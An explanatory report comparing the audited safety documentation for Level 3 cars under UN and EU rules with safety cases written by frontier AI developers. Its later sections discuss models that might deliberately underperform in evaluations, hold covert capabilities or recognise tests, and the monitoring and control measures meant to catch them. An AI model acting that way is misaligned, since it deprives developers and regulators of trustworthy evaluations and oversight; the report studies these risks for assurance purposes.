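# Audited Safety Concepts for Level 3 Cars and Safety Cases for Frontier AI

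## Basic concepts: Level 3 driving, type approval and safety cases

In Level 3 driving automation, a system does all the driving under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over when the system requests it. The name comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard for the vocabulary of automated driving, which defines six levels from 0 to 5. In the European Union and other places that use type approval, a public authority must examine the evidence for such a car's safety before the manufacturer may sell it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have begun to write documents with a similar aim, called "safety cases", a term borrowed from older industries such as nuclear power.

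### A motorway journey

The first automated driving function covered by international rules was the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which keeps a car in its lane on a motorway and controls its speed. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains these rules and specifies, almost second by second, how a journey must proceed.

When a driver on a motorway presses the button to activate the system, it may switch on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over. A self-check must also find no relevant failure, the data recorder must work, and the weather and the road must permit operation. Pedestrians and cyclists must be banned from the road, and a physical barrier must separate the two directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met later, the system must, with few exceptions, start handing the driving back at once.

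From then on the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. It may drive at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes by itself during an automatic stop. At 60 km/h it stays at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. The driver may watch a film on the dashboard screen where national traffic law allows it, but may not sleep. The system monitors the driver and must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, from the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must request a takeover.

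Some kilometres on, the car's sensors pick up roadworks. The system issues a takeover request (the regulation calls it a "transition demand"), which combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and the film stops. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or a load fallen from a lorry, the system issues the request when it detects them. For an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point even if nobody reacts. The car keeps driving after the request, and the warning becomes more insistent after four seconds at the latest. Normally the driver takes hold of the wheel, and the system confirms that the driver is attentive and switches off.

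If the driver does nothing, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request, unless there is a serious failure, in which case it may begin immediately. The car turns on its hazard lights, slows down at a rate that should not exceed 4 m/s², and stops in its lane or, if it can get there safely, in a better place such as the hard shoulder. It stays there until a person drives it away. A car that holds 130 km/h for those ten seconds covers about 360 metres and needs another 160 or so to stop at 4 m/s², so the system has to drive competently for more than half a kilometre after the request.

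At Level 2 the car also steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and supervise the system throughout. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures and limits, so everyone aboard is a passenger while it is driving. SAE International assigns the fallback at Level 3 to the person, but its levels are minimum capabilities, and the UN rules add the automatic stop. The levels describe functions rather than whole cars, so one car can have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 function for traffic jams.

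### Who approves the car

Type approval is an authority's decision, before sale, that a type of vehicle meets the rules. The authority certifies the type once, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds conforms to that type. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer is responsible for every aspect of the approval, including parts of the car that it did not design or build. The approval authority of a member state designates an organisation, called a technical service, to carry out tests and assessments. The authority can issue, refuse or withdraw the certificate.

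To have an ALKS approved, the manufacturer submits documents and a representative car. The authority, or the technical service on its behalf, must then establish through spot checks and tests that the argument in the documents is strong enough and that the manufacturer works in the way they describe. Under the United Nations regulation, the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety over the lifetime of the system, even after approval. The regulation belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's approval can give a manufacturer access to many markets. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the agreement.

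In the United States, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not certify vehicles. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply with the federal safety standards, and they must by law exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. The government enforces the standards afterwards, through a testing programme that NHTSA has run since 1968 and through civil penalties. The law also requires the standards to be specific and objective, which suits a braking distance better than a general claim that a car drives safely. The law firm Sidley Austin noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that no federal regulation yet covered automated driving systems as such. An American manufacturer may write the same analyses as a European one, but it does not have to convince a federal official with them before it sells the first car.

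### Faults, misreadings and unreasonable risk

A car can be dangerous because something in it has broken or even though everything in it works. Safety engineers treat these as separate problems with separate standards.

Functional safety, covered by the standard ISO 26262, is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. For example, a front radar might fail at 100 km/h. The engineers must have foreseen this failure, given the system a way to detect it, and made sure that the remaining sensors can guide the car until the driver takes over or the car stops.

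ISO 21448 covers the second problem, under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the system performs inadequately or a person misuses it. For example, a working camera delivers a sharp picture, but the software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle, and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. A self-check would report no fault, and a spare camera of the same kind would show the same shadow. The United Nations regulation calls this field "operational safety". Its examples include false and missed detections, fog, rain, shadows, sunlight, and foreseeable errors by drivers and other road users.

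Both definitions depend on the operational design domain (ODD), the set of declared conditions, such as road type, speed, time of day and weather, in which the system is meant to drive. The regulation fixes the outer limits, but a manufacturer can declare a much narrower ODD, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h. A narrow ODD makes the car less useful but its safety easier to demonstrate, because the manufacturer has to show freedom from unreasonable risk only within the declared conditions. The car must also recognise when it is about to leave those conditions.

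UN Regulation No. 157 defines "unreasonable risk" as more overall risk to the occupants and other road users than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle poses. A system that is only safer than the average driver would not pass, because that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Since the definition concerns overall risk, it would by itself allow a car to do worse than a person in some rare situation if it did better elsewhere. But a separate rule forbids the system to cause any collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

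The definition of a careful driver contains no numbers, so the United Nations regulation offers mathematical models of driver performance as guidance. One model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at up to 6 m/s². If another car cuts in and a driver with these limits could not avoid a crash, the situation counts as unpreventable. Regulators can dispute the two figures, but the comparison with a human driver gives them specific assumptions to debate.

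### What a safety case is

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Readers start by assuming the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A folder of test reports or a list of good practices that the company followed is therefore not a safety case, because the reader still has to work out why the contents show that the system is safe.

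For example, suppose the manufacturer of the car on the motorway journey claims that it will begin to stop within 60 seconds if the driver falls asleep. The argument adds up the longest possible delays. The system treats the driver as alert for at most 30 seconds after the last sign of alertness, then warns for at most 15 seconds. It then requests a takeover and, in this design, waits ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre. The total is at most 55 seconds. The evidence might be timer logs from track tests and recordings of volunteers asleep in the driver's seat.

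Writing out the argument shows that the sum works only if a sleeping person gives no false signs of alertness. If the camera software accepts fluttering eyelids and a nodding head as two signs of alertness, the 30-second count will keep restarting, and the claim will be false even though every timer log is accurate. A reviewer who can see the argument knows to ask how many volunteers there were and whether any wore sunglasses.

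Engineers usually draw larger safety cases as diagrams in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation puts a goal (the claim) at the top, divides it into smaller goals using stated strategies, and ends with items of evidence, called "solutions". Claims-Arguments-Evidence uses the three elements in its name.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other industries adopted it after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that companies could comply with fixed design rules without examining the safety of their systems comprehensively.

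Buhl and colleagues report the objection that safety cases can create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Safety engineers call the typical failure "paper safety", in which someone writes the safety case to confirm a decision already made.

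Car regulation is now adopting the term "safety case" as well. UN Regulation No. 157 uses "safety concept" for the manufacturer's description of the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, with and without faults. A description of measures is less than an argument that they suffice, but the authority must also judge the strength of the argumentation, so the file as a whole has to serve much of the purpose of a safety case. Newer UN rules, which cover automated driving systems in general, use the term "safety case" itself, and Sidley calls the safety case their "center of gravity". A UN forum approved these rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries with type approval is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months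 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

### Why AI developers took up the term

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. This threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model can stop qualifying without changing. The models' generality matters more here, because an ALKS does one job on one kind of road, whereas a single frontier model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs for anyone who opens an account.

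There are no settled design rules for such models, but a safety case does not need them. The developer states what has to be true for the release to be safe enough and chooses how to show it. Buhl and colleagues consider this flexibility a main attraction, because rules written for one generation of models may not fit the next. They also expect developers to find gaps in their reasoning when they have to spell it out, and outsiders to find more. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024.

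Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, doubt that people working on AI have adopted the practice of safety cases along with the term. In the older industries, engineers begin the case at the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues argue that people working on AI concentrate on the moment of release and tend to reason that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines, they say, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and tests are one step among many. They also object to a published diagram in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

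Their criticism matters because advocates of AI safety cases cite the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and that record supports their argument only to the extent that AI developers do what those industries do. The Level 3 car is a good test because its manufacturer also has to argue that complex software is safe in an open environment, and has to convince an authority that can refuse approval. Which parts of the car file have a counterpart in what AI developers produce, and does that counterpart carry the same weight?

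## What a Level 3 manufacturer must document

Annex 4 of the United Nations regulation on ALKS sets out in eleven pages what the manufacturer must write down and show. It belongs to the 01 series of amendments, which came into force in January 2023 and covers speeds up to 130 km/h. The original text covered speeds only up to 60 km/h.

### Three parts in two places

The file has three parts. The information document is a short description that the manufacturer submits with its application, and it becomes part of the approval. The formal documentation package describes the system and its safety measures in detail, and the authority uses it as the reference for later checks. The confidential material consists of the safety analyses and validation results, which the annex treats as the manufacturer's intellectual property. The manufacturer keeps this material but must open it to inspection, for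 instance at its engineering offices.

The authority must keep the formal package available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, and the manufacturer must keep the confidential material for ten years from the same date. Many cars stay on the road for more than ten years, so some may still be in use when their documentation can be discarded.

Under this division, the authority's archive describes the safety measures, but the manufacturer keeps most of the reasoning for why they are sufficient. An official who wants to re-examine that reasoning after a crash needs the manufacturer's copy and a way to confirm that the assessors saw the same version. For this reason, the technical service must record the exact versions of the documents it inspected.

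The annex also requires the documents to be short and still give evidence that specialists from every relevant field took part in the design. So the assessor receives an explanation of the system and asks for the engineering records behind it where something looks doubtful.

### What the system does and what it consists of

The formal package begins with a description of the system's functions and its control strategies, which are the ways it adapts to conditions, such as lowering its top speed in heavy rain. The assessor learns from this description what the car is supposed to do. A test can reveal a deviation only if somebody has first written down the intended behaviour, and the annex requires the test results to match the description.

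The manufacturer must also declare automated driving functions that are installed in the car but switched off. Otherwise it could sell cars with a dormant function and activate it after the file's review had ended. The annex applies to these functions before anyone may use them.

The annex mentions machine learning only once, where it requires a manufacturer that uses "continuous learning algorithms" to document the data processing. This requirement does not seem to cover a neural network that the manufacturer trains before the sale and then leaves unchanged. The rest of the file covers such a network the same way as any other software.

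The manufacturer must also list the system's inputs and outputs. For each input, meaning a variable that the system senses or receives, it gives the working range and the effect on the car's behaviour. For each output, meaning a variable that the system controls, it states how far the control extends and whether it is direct or runs through another vehicle system. The input list shows the assessor what information the car acts on and where that information stops being reliable. For example, if a camera works only above a certain level of light, either the ODD must exclude darker conditions or another sensor must cover them. The output list shows how much control the system has over the car. If the system can brake only through a separate brake controller, the hazard analysis should also cover faults in that controller.

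The package then states the limits of the ODD and lists the types of situation in which the system will ask the driver to take over. It explains how the driver activates, overrides and deactivates the system, and what prevents someone from switching it off by accident. It also explains how the system recognises that the driver is available, and documents the evidence for the signs it uses. The assessor can then see where the manufacturer's safety claim ends and how the car detects that it is approaching that limit.

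The manufacturer must then provide a list of components and a schematic drawing. The drawing must cover perception and mapping, decision-making, the data recorder and any remote supervision centre. Circuit diagrams show the electrical connections. If several signals share a line and their order could affect safety, the manufacturer states which has priority. These drawings help the assessor find hidden dependencies. For example, two sensors may look like independent backups on the list of components, but the circuit diagram may show that one power cable feeds both.

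The assessor also has to know whether the car on the test track matches the documents. Each unit therefore carries an identification of its hardware and software version, which must change whenever a modification alters the unit's function under the regulation. By using the identification, the manufacturer affirms that the equipment matches the document. The annex also requires the manufacturer to report where each sensor sits, the materials around it, its surface finish, and critical tolerances such as the installation angle. A radar that works well on the test car may detect less from behind a differently painted bumper. The manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, and the authority assesses them again.

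### The safety concept

The documentation described so far covers the car itself. In the safety concept, the manufacturer argues that the car is safe, starting with a statement that the system poses no unreasonable risk to anyone in the car or on the road around it.

On the annex's model assessment form, this declaration is a single sentence between the description of signal flows and the outline of the software. The only signature line on the form belongs to the technical service, which signs for the tests it carried out. The declaration establishes that the manufacturer is the one claiming the system is safe, though it doesn't prove that claim. The technical service reports what it examined and measured.

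The manufacturer must explain the software's outline architecture, name the design methods and tools, and show how it arrived at the system's logic during development. The assessor cannot read every line of code or test every combination of inputs, and so needs to know whether the development process was good enough to catch errors that tests would miss.

The manufacturer then explains what the design does when something fails. In the annex's three examples, the system carries on with the parts that still work, switches to a separate backup, or withdraws the automated function. For partial operation, the manufacturer states which failures trigger it, what the reduced system can still do and how it warns the driver. For a backup, it explains how the changeover works, how much redundancy there is, how the backup checks itself and what its limits are. If the design withdraws the function, all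 the corresponding control signals must stop, and the process must follow the regulation's rules on takeover and stopping. The assessor can use this information to work out what can still drive the car after a failure, and for how long.

### The analyses and the validation results

The confidential material contains the analysis of how the system avoids or mitigates hazards. The authority looks for an analysis of hazards and risks for the whole vehicle. For the system, the manufacturer must have used established methods of hazard analysis to work from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. The authority also inspects the validation plans and results, including the manufacturer's criteria for accepting a result.

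The annex lists the minimum content of these analyses:

- interactions with other vehicle systems, such as brakes and steering;
- failures of the system and its reactions to them;
- situations without any fault in which the system misunderstands its surroundings or the people around it;
- the choice of test scenarios and validation tools;
- the way the system makes driving decisions, including emergency manoeuvres;
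- misuse and mistakes by the driver, and deliberate tampering;
- cyberattacks that affect safety.

The manufacturer must also list the parameters that the system monitors and the warning it gives for each failure, and describe the measures against heat, dust, water and packed ice. The assessor uses this material to check whether the manufacturer has thought of the relevant dangers and taken a measure that works against each one.

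Suppose an assessor checks how the documents cover packed snow on the front radar. The input list gives the radar's working range, and the installation data show what lies in front of it. The analysis should list the loss of the radar's view as a hazard and lead to a measure, perhaps a heated cover and a routine that detects a blocked sensor. The safety concept should describe what the car does once the routine detects a blockage, and the list of warnings should include what the driver sees and hears. The validation results should include drives in snow. If the manufacturer tested the heater only in a cold, dry chamber, the assessor would have to compare the documents to find that gap.

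The manufacturer must use its validation results to compare the system with human driving in two ways. First, it sets an overall target and shows that introducing the system will not increase the total risk to occupants and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles. It then makes the same comparison for each safety-relevant scenario, so that excellent lane keeping cannot make up for poor reactions to cars that cut in.

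The annex sets no number for either comparison. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and the authority judges whether they are appropriate. Both comparisons refer to manually driven vehicles, but the annex's definition of unreasonable risk refers to a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. The stricter definition should prevail, because the validation has to demonstrate freedom from unreasonable risk. An assessor should still ask which drivers the manufacturer had in mind when it set its target, because accident statistics for all drivers give an easier benchmark than those for careful drivers.

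### An argument in substance

The annex never uses the term "safety case", but the file contains the four elements of one that Buhl and colleagues identify. Its objective is freedom from unreasonable risk, its scope is the ODD, its arguments come from the design provisions and analyses, and its evidence comes from the validation results. The authority must verify that the "argumentation" is "strong enough". For the hazards it selects, it must also establish that the argumentation is understandable, logical and implemented in the system.

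The engineering paper *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about automated vehicles in general. It notes that international regulation already requires a "safety argumentation" for type approval. It adds that collecting the documents the standards prescribe is no longer enough, and that manufacturers need a coherent argument for how the evidence contributes to safety.

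But the annex does not require the manufacturer to write out one continuous argument from the declaration down to the test results. For example, the camera software may mistake a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. In an ALKS file, the input list describes the camera, the layout shows how its signal reaches the brakes, the analysis lists shadows as a hazard, and the validation results include drives under bridges. Even if all of this is correct, the assessor may still have to work out why the car will not brake hard for a shadow.

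A safety case would state that claim explicitly. The argument might be that the car brakes hard only when the radar confirms the obstacle, and the evidence might be recordings from many bridges at different times of day. Writing the argument down reveals a drawback. The radar would also fail to confirm a real obstacle that reflects radar poorly, so the manufacturer needs a further claim about such obstacles.

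The authority approves a vehicle type for service if it concludes from the documents, audits and tests it has seen that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the manufacturer stays responsible after approval. If an assumption in the file turns out to be false three years later, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the authority accepted it, so it has a reason to keep checking its assumptions after the sale.

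### The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU rules for vehicles that never need a driver to take over on the move. As first published, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed start and end points, and cars that park themselves in a car park. A vehicle may have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but control may pass between the person and the system only while the vehicle is stationary. A Level 3 car hands over control at motorway speed, so these rules do not cover it. The Commission leaves such cars to UN Regulation No. 157.

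The two files have much in common. The Commission's template for the information document also has a "safety concept" heading, under which the manufacturer states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, outlines the software architecture and explains how the system handles failures. The Commission says it requires this documentation because automated driving systems are so complex that the manufacturer's documentation must supplement performance requirements and tests.

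The template requires some information that an ALKS manufacturer may keep among its confidential analyses. It has entries for the acceptance criteria and the demonstration of compliance, and the manufacturer must describe how it selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary traffic, critical scenarios include rare events and conditions such as low sun that blinds a camera, and failure scenarios begin with a broken component. The authority so has at least an outline of the validation in its own archive.

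The Commission uses a different benchmark, however. It compares the vehicle with a manually driven one in comparable transport services and situations, and its definition does not require the human driver to be competent or careful. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* criticizes regulation for using different notions of safety, and these definitions support that criticism. Two manufacturers could both affirm that their vehicles are free from unreasonable risk and mean different things by that.

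### Rules that require a safety case by name

The UN forum adopted general rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, such as the members of the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the two share a technical foundation, but the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into law.

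Both versions require the manufacturer to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Sidley, whose account describes the draft of early 2026, the safety case must demonstrate that the system is free from unreasonable risk and that whatever risk remains is below that threshold. To do so, the manufacturer has to:

- define the safety objectives;
- describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic;
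- identify the hazards and show how the design mitigates them;
- show that validation was sufficient for the intended use, with simulation, track tests and drives on real roads.

The new rules still use the term "safety concept". One paragraph, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* reproduces, requires the safety concept to describe how the manufacturer selected scenarios to cover the situations the system can reasonably be expected to meet. This matters because a manufacturer can pass every test it sets itself if it chooses the tests badly. Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit this selection, and gives a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, which matches the stricter definition in the ALKS regulation.

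Sidley notes that the manufacturer must also monitor the system in service after the sale, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to revise the safety case's account of the hazards.

The larger change is that the draft Global Technical Regulation leaves more for the manufacturer to decide and justify. The ALKS regulation contains many fixed numbers, such as the distance of 1.6 seconds to the vehicle in front at 60 km/h, and the manufacturer's argument covers what they leave open. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft, which provides, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Under such a rule, a manufacturer has to choose a following distance and argue that it is long enough. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record the drafting group's Japanese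 co-chair explaining that the rules are intended to rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

This makes the rules usable for vehicles and technologies that nobody has designed yet, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement. One authority may accept an argument that another would reject, and under the UN Regulation the stricter authority would normally have to recognise the other's approval. The drafters address this with a guidance and interpretation document that covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence manufacturers should provide. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), one purpose of the document is to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules in the same way.

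Some basic questions were still open during drafting. Inside Global Tech reports that experts at a February 2026 workshop were still discussing how much documentation a safety case should include. In October, the European Commission listed generating evidence for safety cases among the matters that needed further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### When the new rules apply, and to whom

Under the United Nations notice, UN Regulation No. 185 should count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. At least 12 of the 57 parties would have to object to stop it. A country can agree to the regulation but announce that it will not apply it when it takes effect.

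The guidance document will come later. The experts submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 for discussion that month, and GlobalAutoRegs lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date. So the first manufacturers may have to write safety cases, and the first authorities may have to judge them, with only a draft of the common guidance.

The Global Technical Regulation has no effect in a country until that country acts on it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty is expected to start a process to incorporate all or part of the text, and to give written notice if it finds it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not incorporate the regulation. However, NHTSA has begun to revise its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking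 comments until July 2027.

China has moved faster, publishing a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the country was basing its national rules on the draft, with more detailed provisions of its own.

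Level 3 systems fall within the scope of the new UN rules, according to Inside Global Tech. The rules distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from those that do not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal to clarify in the guidance that both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place after it leaves its ODD.

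| Rules | Vehicles | Open to Level 3? | Main safety document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Cars and other vehicles with ALKS, on motorways and similar roads | Yes | Safety concept with supporting analyses | In force |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in set areas, on set routes or in car parks | No | Safety concept with supporting analyses | In force |
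| UN Regulation No. 185 | Vehicles with automated driving systems in general | Yes | Safety case | In force from late January 2027 unless too many parties object |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Vehicles with automated driving systems in general | Yes | Safety case | Adopted, but each country decides whether to make it law |

The future of the ALKS file is less clear. Inside Global Tech expects the European Union to adopt Regulation No. 185 quickly and to require approval under it for every car at Level 3 or above. But the article counts ALKS among the driver assistance systems, although an ALKS does all the driving itself, so the forecast may rest on a misreading of Regulation No. 157. The UN working party was still amending that regulation in September 2026, including its provisions on safety management, which suggests that the experts expect manufacturers to keep using it. A manufacturer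 with a motorway system may then be able to choose between the two regulations. Regulation No. 157 does not cover Level 3 systems on roads with pedestrians or without a central barrier, so the manufacturer of such a system would have to write a safety case under the new rules.

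## What AI developers document, and which parts correspond

Annex 4 lists, paragraph by paragraph, what a car manufacturer must write, but frontier AI developers have no equivalent. They took the outline of their documents from research papers and their own policies, and the European Union and California have since added legal duties. The documents differ between companies but draw on a small set of arguments for why a model is safe enough.

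### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted these arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe as long as existing measures, such as monitoring, surround it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
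- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. A car manufacturer cannot start at the top, because any car can kill at 130 km/h. An ALKS file combines trustworthiness (the system drives well) with control (backups and an automatic stop limit the harm when it does not).

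Clymer and colleagues also propose six steps for building a case, modelled on the failure analyses that engineers use. The developer defines the system and the decision to be made, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into smaller parts, assesses what each part could do alone, and assesses what they could do together. The "system" includes every running copy of the model, the software around it and the people who review suspicious outputs. The paper's example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% probability of catastrophe over the period of use.

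### From a broad claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Some worked at the UK AI Security Institute and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their template uses the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation and starts from the claim that the AI system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. They put this threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI.

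The overall claim divides into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over the system. The template follows the cyber branch, and its worked example reaches a test score in five steps:

1. The released system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses none through conventional attacks, which resemble attacks that experts already know.
3. It cannot help a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
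4. It cannot lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level on two sets of exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
5. In a specified test, its score did not exceed the apprentice's.

Each claim is narrower than the one above it, so the developer has to explain why the narrower claim is enough. At the third step, the developer has chosen one combination of attacker, method and target out of many. Under the template, the developer tests the easiest harmful combinations, because a system that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

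The fourth step replaces real infrastructure with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. These exercises are easy to mark, but they count as evidence only if success in them predicts success in a real attack. To check this, the developer can ask experts, or measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only an internet search.

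At the last step, a low score might only mean that the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability. They should therefore give it tools, look for better instructions and train it on examples of successful attacks until further effort brings little improvement. The template also covers the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms.

Goemans and colleagues attach objections, called "defeaters", to the weak points of the argument. For example, commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to pick exercises that the model does badly. Some attack methods are secret, so a developer may not know which ones to test. A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators and get better performance from the same model. Annex 4 does not require a car manufacturer to record the best objections to its own file, although a good assessor will look for them.

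Novel attacks need a different argument, because nobody can list them in advance. The template's evidence is that the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the system offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues criticise this branch of the diagram for its missing argument, though the surrounding text supplies much of the reasoning. The text also includes two defeaters: the harm may come faster than the response, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its product.

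Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that inability arguments would not remain the main kind for long, since models would eventually acquire the dangerous capabilities. This has happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted users and gives Fable, the same model, safeguards that block risky requests. A developer could still use the template's chain of claims for such a model, but it would have to change "cannot" to "cannot, given the safeguards" and include attempts to get round the safeguards in its tests.

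### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

The most general document is the company's safety framework, which typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish a framework, and Buhl and colleagues counted four that had already done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, later put the number of published frameworks at more than eleven.

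To make a safety case, a developer would have to follow its framework and also justify it, for instance by explaining why a model just below a threshold is safe enough to release.

Developers publish a system card with a model's release to report what they tested. In the September card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The card thus contains an inability argument for novel weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic has to rely on control, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

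Risk reports come closest to a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot version at Anthropic in October 2025, as practice for duties the company expected to have later. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published its first regular risk report in February 2026. In April it added an update for a new model, Mythos Preview, and rated the risk as still very low but higher than for earlier models.

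Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, now governs the scope, timing, and contents of these reports, what the company may redact, and outside review.

### The claims in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section on it centres on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and argues through eight numbered claims:

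1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do harmful things unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that shows only in particular contexts is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatens to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's measures are likely to mitigate it.
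6. If unknown pervasive misalignment does so, they are somewhat likely to mitigate it.
7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Three of the four kinds of argument appear in the report's eight claims. The first claim is about inability, the next three are mostly about trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth are about control. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes its review. This resembles deference, the fourth kind, but the review comes after the overall rating and is not one of the eight claims.

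Anthropic supports the third claim with experience of its earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each line of evidence supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but the overall conclusion is "very unlikely". Combining the evidence to reach this stronger conclusion is sound only if the four lines are at least partly independent. If one blind spot affected all of them, together they would provide little more support than one alone.

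For the fifth claim, Anthropic separates harm it could reverse from harm it could not, and use inside the company from use by customers. An appendix describes automated systems that check records of what the models did, and preventive measures such as isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and protection against model theft.

A separate passage on limitations serves the same purpose as the template's defeaters. In it, Anthropic concedes that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

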